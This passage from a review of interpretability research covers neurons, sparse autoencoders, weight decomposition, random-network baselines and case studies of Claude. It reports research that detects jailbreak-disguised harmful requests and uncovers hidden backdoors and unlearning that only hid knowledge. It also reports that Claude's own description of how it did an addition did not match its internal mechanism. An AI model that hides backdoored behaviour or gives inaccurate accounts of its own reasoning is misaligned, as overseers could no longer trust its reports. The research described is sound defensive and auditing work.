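Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1 with later design improvements. In the original, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. In the improved versions, which had the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts, but the smaller versions instead had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car. This tests the two accounts directly, though only in image networks that he had redesigned.

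Language networks need a slightly different count. In many recent ones, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers,

$$h = g\,\sigma(g) \times u,$$

where $g$ acts as a gate and $u$ can be positive or negative. With $g = 3$, a neuron outputs 5.7 if $u = 2$ and −5.7 if $u = -2$, and these may have different meanings. Cammarata therefore counts a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

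The estimate depends on how much weak activity counts and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalisation and counts the result as an orderly extension of one job, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs.

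In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable. The networks, the tools and the definition of success have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent doesn't measure the effect of any one change.

*Media Monitor* also reports three other researchers' reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading network works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know what most parts of a network respond to without knowing how they work together. Cammarata says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

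### Predicting what a neuron will do

A month later, Goodfire published more systematic tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts network. Each layer of such a network has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2.0, this would be a rise of 0.058, which would typically make the probability given to the correct token about 6 per cent lower. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top or bottom 3 per cent of its activations. Researchers can therefore leave out most weak activity with little effect on predictions on average, so the objection about weak responses is less serious.

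Sparse activity can still be meaningless, so Tigges and colleagues also looked at what each neuron does. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

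They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** An AI judge used the description to decide whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** An AI system used the description to predict the neuron's activity token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the neuron restored 73 per cent of the performance that could be restored after ablating it.
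- **Writing new text:** An AI system used the description to write text that made the neuron more active than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are stronger than checking whether a label matches a neuron's top examples, because a wrong description can fail on text its writer hasn't seen. Simulation is the most informative, since it tests the effect on the network. Detection is easier to pass. If a neuron responded to Colorado but to nowhere else in America, the description "American places" would still distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text.

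The choice of text may also have made the results look better. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, including nonsense, attempts to bypass a network's safeguards, and patterns that the network must learn from the prompt. An explanation that works on familiar text may not help with unexpected behaviour, which is often what people most want to understand.

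### Smaller shares but more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent came from a single network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open networks with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts networks. The test measured how many neurons each network had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent.

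In all four families of dense networks, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as the networks grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 network has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
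| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own result also looks less impressive when the count includes the neurons in the tested network's shared expert, which is active for every token. Tigges and colleagues left all of these neurons on, and counting them raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. When all the neurons are ranked together, the network needs 12 per cent of them.

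Mixture-of-experts networks may also be unusually favourable to neurons as units of explanation. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense networks. The router may be part of the reason, because if it sends only computer code to one expert, every neuron there will seem to specialise in code. inneratom-ai tested this by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. In two networks the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai did not test Goodfire's network, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

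The post invited a response from Goodfire but had no comments a day after publication. Cammarata's essay suggests one possible answer, which is that larger networks need more neurons because they divide concepts more finely, as when one car neuron becomes many. That would explain how the number of neurons can grow while each stays easy to describe, but it wouldn't make the complete explanation any shorter.

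The figure of 286,000 is compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons because the two tests measure different things. A network has to keep everything that contributes to any next token to preserve its average predictions, whereas researchers explaining why it predicted "are" rather than "is" can ignore whatever affects both words equally. The larger number shows how far researchers are from explaining a whole prediction, but it is little evidence of how hard a specific choice is to explain. It also measures sparsity rather than meaning, so Cammarata's estimate of 90 per cent still needs a separate test, which inneratom-ai plans to carry out.

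### What a neuron adds to the output

The tests so far have mostly described neurons by when they are active. In work done as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron contributes (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. The neuron may respond to many kinds of text, but its activation changes only the vector's size and sign.

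They read these lists as words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a grid that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these grids over many positions in text and uses the result to estimate which words a list of numbers makes the network more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some positions distort the average and that grouping similar activations before averaging gives better readings.

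One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. The prompts have nothing else obvious in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Each fact involved many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make the network give a wrong answer, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, they also used neurons to detect harmful text and steer behaviour.

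Judging neurons by their output removes some apparent polysemanticity, but it also changes what the explanation covers. "This neuron adds John" explains how the network produced the name. It doesn't explain why the neuron activates when the answer is John, which would require describing its inputs too. The J-lens may also miss contributions that affect later calculations without making any particular word more likely.

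These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Compression is more necessary in the residual stream because all the layers share it. For example, a network with four layers of 3,072 neurons and a residual stream of 768 numbers has 16 neurons for every number in the stream, so the lists of numbers that the neurons add to the stream must overlap. Linsefors also argues that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is correct, SAEs may still be needed for the residual stream even if neurons are the better choice inside MLPs.

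### Decomposing the weights

A list of interpretable neurons leaves out attention, which was also the main gap in the attribution graphs described earlier. Several attention heads can share a computation, so single heads may not be the right units either. Researchers at Apollo Research and later Goodfire have developed methods that split the weights into components and work the same way for attention and MLPs.

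The idea is to write each grid of weights $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out. Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. Suppose $v_c$ is (1, 0) and $u_c$ is (0, 1). Given the activation (3, 5), the piece reads 3 and outputs (0, 3). Given (0, 5), it outputs nothing, so a researcher can remove it without affecting that input.

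A weight matrix can be split up in many ways, so the methods look for a split in which the network needs as few pieces as possible for each input. It must also be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, both count as needed, because removing only one of them would change the score, even though removing both would not.

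The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, which made the method expensive. Stochastic parameter decomposition, published later that year, introduced the smaller pieces above. It trains a second network to give each piece an importance $g_c$ from 0 to 1 for each token. In simplified form, training minimises

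$$D\big(f(x \mid W),\, f(x \mid W_m)\big) + \beta \sum_c g_c^{\,p}, \qquad W_m = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two sets of predictions and each multiplier $m_c$ lies between $g_c$ and 1. An important piece has to stay on, but an unimportant one can be off, on or anywhere in between. The second term penalises the method for marking too many pieces as important.

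The stochastic method chooses the multipliers at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduced a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition, which also searches for the multipliers that do the most damage.

On toy networks, these methods recovered known mechanisms that were spread over several neurons, overlapped with one another or needed more than one dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network on which the basic objective could fail. The network runs 64 circuits, one at a time, and circuits that share neurons can merge into a single piece without raising the penalty. Some of the researchers' own decompositions seemed to have this fault, with pieces that did two unrelated jobs depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The researchers therefore added a penalty on pieces that are important too often. Neurons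 with a positive and a negative pole present a similar difficulty.

### How far weight decomposition has scaled

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language network with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important for a given token.

The network's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the pieces on and $\Delta$ removed, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important pieces on. The network had reached that higher level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. By the same measure, an SAE with 16 million features in one layer of GPT-4 recovered about 10 per cent. The weight decomposition replaced much more of its network, but GPT-4 is so much larger that the figures are hard to compare.

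The method did less well on its own strictest requirement, that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. A search for damaging combinations produced a difference in predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, while setting every weight grid to zero produced a difference of 67. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible search. There is a case for this, since thousands of tiny errors can do great harm if a search aligns them, as the worst-case bounds in compact proofs showed. But the method meets the requirement only approximately.

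Weight components showed their clearest advantage over learned features when Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many components were available. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the original. The number of features used by transcoders grew roughly in proportion to transcoder size, and further tests showed that the transcoders were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

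Splitting a computation raises the method's error because training may switch unimportant pieces back on. Suppose the method splits one computation into three narrow copies, each for different text, and marks only one as important for a given token. If all three are on, the output is about three times too large. In an SAE or transcoder, by contrast, splitting can improve the score. Solving this problem took a different choice of parts and a different test of whether they are needed. Giving an SAE more features or a weaker penalty would not have solved it.

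The other comparisons with transcoders were closer. The weight pieces preserved the network's predictions better at a given level of sparsity when each method used its standard training objective. This general advantage disappeared when the objectives were matched, though the weight decomposition depended less on being tested in the same way as it was trained. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features in a test where an AI judge had to pick out the one passage in five that didn't activate a given piece or feature.

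In attention, most pieces spanned several heads. One was active on forms of "to be" and helped to search for earlier words, while another helped those searches find "there" and "it". Bushnaq and colleagues also used their account of the weights to edit how the network predicts emoticons. Olah and colleagues proposed testing circuits by predicting the effects of such edits, but one success on a small network is only a proof of concept. In a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger networks. The network that Tigges and colleagues studied has about 500 times as many parameters as the one Bushnaq and colleagues edited.

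### Training networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks with a similar loss.

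One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The explanation includes the attention step and is short enough to check connection by connection.

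For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may be moving in the same direction, because gated neurons and mixtures of experts both encourage sparse activity. If so, some of the recent success with neurons comes from changes in the networks, as it did when Cammarata redesigned InceptionV1, and may not extend to older designs.

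A circuit from a specially trained network may also not explain the networks people already use. Networks can do the same task in different ways, as the clock and pizza networks did with modular addition. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training a sparse network together with an existing dense one, adding connections that translate between the two networks' activations. Their results are preliminary.

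## Comparisons with random networks and simpler methods

Neurons, SAE features and weight components have all scored well on tests of how easy they are to describe, but these scores mean little without a comparison. Researchers can run the same method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing to explain. They can also compare an interpretability method with a much simpler one on a practical task. Random networks and simpler methods have both done surprisingly well in these comparisons.

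### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them. The first had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third kept the trained list of numbers for each token and randomised everything else. As a control, they ran the trained network on inputs that gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so that no feature could respond consistently to anything in the text.

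An AI system then described 100 features from each SAE. It used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage showed where a feature was active. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the system rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgement gives 1.

In the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In the smallest networks, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer network from a random one.

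A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it scrambles its input without destroying it. Suppose a token's list of numbers is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ their strengths. If a random layer multiplies the list by $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has new directions but the same strengths. An SAE can find the new directions even though the layer has learned nothing. The nonlinear step in an MLP doesn't seem to prevent this. When Heap and colleagues passed toy data and word vectors through random MLPs, the outputs were, if anything, easier to describe with a few features than the inputs.

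Many features in the random networks responded to a single token, such as "trainers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. Entropy rose in later layers in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Only the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to describe.

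Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They leave open whether SAEs do find more. Their results also show that the score is a poor guide to whether refining an SAE has improved it. They trained a very small SAE on a Pythia network with 1 billion parameters, with only four features active at a time instead of the usual 32. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its features were about as easy to describe.

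### Descriptions that change with the text

A description can also depend on which text a researcher uses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the last layer of BERT, a Google language network that represents each sentence with 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one collection of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described past events. Those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A description based on only one collection would have been clear but misleading.

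To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the space of the 768 numbers, or a random sample of sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
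| Random sample | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were much rarer in the random samples, so they were real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, and neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's activations arrange sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be near each other, and so similar. In another collection, the furthest sentences are in a different region and have something else in common.

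Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. It is weaker evidence against the MLP neurons that Arora, Tigges and their colleagues studied, because the 768 numbers are the output of a whole layer and so lack the separation that MLP neurons have. But the advice of Bolukbasi and colleagues to test every description on several collections of text applies equally to MLP neurons and SAE features.

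### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to follow the task, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. With a 5 per cent threshold, 10,000 comparisons of noise will produce about 500 false positives.

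In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights. Some patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but a classifier could still do well on a random network. Such a network carries information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to whether a review is positive. Suppose a classifier is right 70 per cent of the time on a trained network and 66 per cent on a random one. Its accuracy on the trained network is 20 percentage points better than guessing, but only 4 of those points can be due to what the network learned.

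Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure a wrong answer. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N),\, e(q))\big],$$

where $q$ is a question about the network $N$, $\mu$ determines how much weight each question gets, and $D$ measures the difference between the network's true answer and the one the explanation gives. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme. Each question asks what the network outputs after one swap, $D$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the accuracy is $1 - L$.

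If even the best explanation has a large error, the researcher has allowed only explanations that are too simple. If several have almost the same error, the researcher should report all of them. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to repeat the analysis with different text samples and random starting points, and report how much the results vary.

The researcher must also name the alternatives that the result rules out. A network with random weights is one. Others are a partly trained network, a network with one block of layers reset, and the original network with shuffled labels. If a researcher runs the method on $B$ random networks and $r$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is usually estimated as

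$$p = \frac{r+1}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The computation required is modest even for large networks, because researchers can make some of these comparisons without retraining.

Méloux and colleagues call comparison with random networks a low bar, because two incompatible explanations can both pass it, no matter how careful the statistics are. They also exempt exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them.

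By the same reasoning, we can check a refinement by also applying it to the interpretability model of a random network. If adding features to an SAE raises its score from 0.80 to 0.85 on a trained network and from 0.78 to 0.83 on a random one, the improvement is no evidence that the extra features describe anything the trained network learned.

### AxBench

A method that finds real structure may still be less useful than a simpler one. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on detecting a concept in text and steering a network to write about it. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so each was supposed to have a matching SAE feature.

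One of the simplest alternatives tested was difference in means. The researcher averages the network's activations on texts that contain a concept, then subtracts the average on texts that don't. If the averages are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4), the concept's direction is (1, 0). This method scored 0.942 for detection on the AUROC scale described above, compared with 0.695 for SAE features.

Much of that difference came from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and used labelled examples to choose the best SAE feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, closing 90 per cent of the gap with difference in means. The SAEs mostly contained features that could detect the concepts, but the descriptions would have led a user to the wrong ones. Once a researcher has labelled examples, difference in means is simpler and still slightly better.

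To test steering, the researchers pushed the network toward a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, while asking the network to include the concept averaged 0.894.

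### A reply on behalf of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results did not do SAEs full justice. They set a feature's strength to a chosen value $\alpha$ and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the feature's direction is $d_i$ and its original strength is $f_i$, the new activation is

$$x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i.$$

In the earlier example, raising the Arabic feature from 2 to 5 changes the activation from (2, 0.3) to (5, 0.3). The 0.3 that the SAE missed is still there. Reconstruction error therefore has no direct effect on this kind of steering, and an SAE with less error won't necessarily steer better.

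Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the AI-written descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matches a tag well if it is active on most posts with the tag and few posts without it. The usual score, F1, depends on how common the tag is. A feature active on every post would score 0.67 for a tag on half the posts but only 0.02 for a tag on one post in a hundred. They used a version of F1 that corrects for tag frequency, then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches.

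Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas they say Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. With these changes, SAE features steered Gemma 2 nearly as well as LoRA had on AxBench. LoRA is a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still worked better, though Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these networks to follow instructions.

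The reply shows that some SAE features steer well and that poor descriptions and settings had hidden this. It doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for every concept a researcher needs, because keeping only the 50 best matches leaves out the concepts for which the SAE did badly. The method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main attractions of SAEs. As for refinement, Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that SAEs with many active features can steer as well as sparser ones, contrary to an earlier study.

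### Detection with little data, faulty data and new kinds of attack

Other researchers looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to have an advantage. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. The standard probe, logistic regression, uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, so with few examples it can easily fit accidental patterns. If an SAE already has a feature for the concept the probe is meant to detect, a probe that uses only a few of the SAE's features should need less data.

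Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this in three ways:

- They trained probes on as few as 2 examples and as many as 1,024.
- They varied the share of examples that contained the concept from 5 to 95 per cent.
- They made up to half of the labels wrong, at which point the labels carry no information.

Their test simulates a researcher who has a "quiver" of methods and picks whichever does best on a held-out part of each dataset. If SAE probes are sometimes the best choice, adding them to the quiver should improve the average result, but it didn't under any of the three conditions.

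This is a fairer test than asking whether SAEs are best overall, because a specialised tool only has to be best some of the time to be useful. SAE probes did perform best on some datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no way of combining them with other methods that consistently outperformed combinations without them. Choosing a method by its held-out results is less reliable when labels are wrong, because the held-out labels are wrong too and may favour the wrong method. They therefore also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on data with wrong labels. Simpler methods also gave similar results to SAEs in revealing misleading correlations and faulty datasets, which SAEs had at first seemed good at.

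Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure at Google DeepMind in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a network's safeguards. They tested the probes on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

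Smith and colleagues had expected a probe built from a few understandable SAE features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the old ones. Instead, ordinary probes were nearly perfect and SAE probes did worse. The researchers became less confident in this reasoning and gave SAE research a lower priority.

One task isn't enough to determine how useful SAEs are, and harmful intent may be an unusually bad match for their features. But harmful intent is the kind of concept people most want to monitor. The result is also what we would expect if narrower features had absorbed parts of a general one, as the "short" feature did with "starts with S".

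### Untrained neurons against trained tools

The network's own neurons are also an alternative to SAEs, and they need no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons. They based the choice on the passages that activated the neurons, automatic descriptions of the neurons, and the words the neurons made more likely according to the J-lens.

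Using the neurons to detect harmful text requires no labelled examples, and it generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, which requires none either. It usually worked worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

These results weaken the case for training an SAE. If a neuron found by searching steers as well as a trained direction, an SAE needs some other advantage to be worth training. The neurons' good results also can't be due to labels. However, they depend partly on an AI agent that selects neurons well, and a list of neurons might be much less useful to someone without such an agent.

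### What losing to a simpler method shows

In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that most studies judge SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. They want researchers to show measurable improvement on a task that matters in the real world. By that standard, the comparisons with baselines are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect or steer a concept that a researcher already knows and has examples of.

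Comparisons with simpler methods are weaker evidence about explanation. Prompting won the steering test, but asking a network to mention baseball doesn't show how the network does it. A probe may detect harmful requests almost perfectly without showing how the network recognises them or whether it uses that information. An interpretability model could therefore do worse than prompting at steering and worse than a probe at detection, and still explain the network's computation better than either.

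Even so, if an ordinary probe detects harmful intent from a weighted sum of activations and a small set of SAE features doesn't, the SAE has either left out some of the information in the activations or spread it over many features. Anyone who treats the SAE as a list of what the network represents will therefore overlook that information. To find out whether the explanation of what the network does also has a gap, a researcher has to intervene on the probe's direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

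The AxBench detection scores show why researchers need to locate a failure before refining anything. The fault there lay mostly in the descriptions, and adding features or reducing error won't correct bad descriptions. Writing better ones might, without any change to the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues think some future form of SAE may be useful, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs are good enough.

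### Finding concepts that nobody listed in advance

The best case for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Difference in means and ordinary probes need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of it first. Paulo and Belrose, for example, found a feature for abbreviated country names, which few researchers would think to collect. A researcher who finds such a feature can then gather examples and test the idea with a simpler method.

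For this purpose, a researcher can treat the presence of a feature as a reason to investigate, and a false lead does little harm because the later test will expose it. A missing feature is more serious. Even large SAEs miss many concepts and training runs disagree, so a researcher can't treat a feature's absence as evidence that the network lacks the concept. Adding features should help more here than it does with detection or steering, because larger SAEs cover rarer concepts.

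For discovery, SAEs should be compared with other methods that need no list of concepts, and here too they now have competitors. In the same study as their detection tests, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a network before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviour that the further training had hidden, including backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears in the text. They also examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Neurons helped to show that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

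Another alternative to SAEs describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As in an SAE, training rewards only accurate reconstruction. The descriptions still became more informative during training, so here a closer fit to the activations came with better explanations, by the researchers' measures. AI agents that used the descriptions also did better than the baselines at investigating a network deliberately trained to misbehave. But the training does not require descriptions to be true, and the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

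## Case studies of large language models

In a case study, researchers try to explain how a network does one particular thing, whereas benchmarks and baseline comparisons use a method's average score over many features or tasks. The most detailed case studies are of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI assistants.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial network released in October 2024. The paper uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, three times as many as the largest one for the 18-layer research network.

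The graph for a prompt asking for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. The first estimates the sum, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The second finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick the right one, in this case 95.

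There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all of them. This made their labels more reliable than labels based only on a feature's strongest examples. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for that longer prompt had the same features as before, so Claude's description did not match the mechanism in the graph.

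The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active on text that contained no sums. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. To test whether Claude was using addition here, the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if Claude was adding, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

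The graph therefore led to a new prediction, which the experiment confirmed. But the account begins only once Claude has two numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how the network recognises that a citation or a table of measurements requires addition, or how it chooses the numbers.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that at the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected Claude, which predicts one token at a time, to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

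To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated one for "green", making the change at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there also changed the middle of the line so that it led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

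This is good evidence of planning, because we would not expect the earlier words to change if the network selected its rhyme only at the end. A feature that only set the topic might also change them, but it should have this effect at other tokens too.

However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Claude does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. A transcoder with more features might help decide between these explanations.

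### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. One clear example can establish that a mechanism exists, but examples chosen this way can't show how common it is. The researchers also judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the network does.

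Some of the missing steps are in attention, and others are in the error terms. When Claude gives the opposite of "small", features for opposites seem to influence features for "large" by changing which tokens attention heads attend to. The graphs keep attention fixed, so they can't show this influence.

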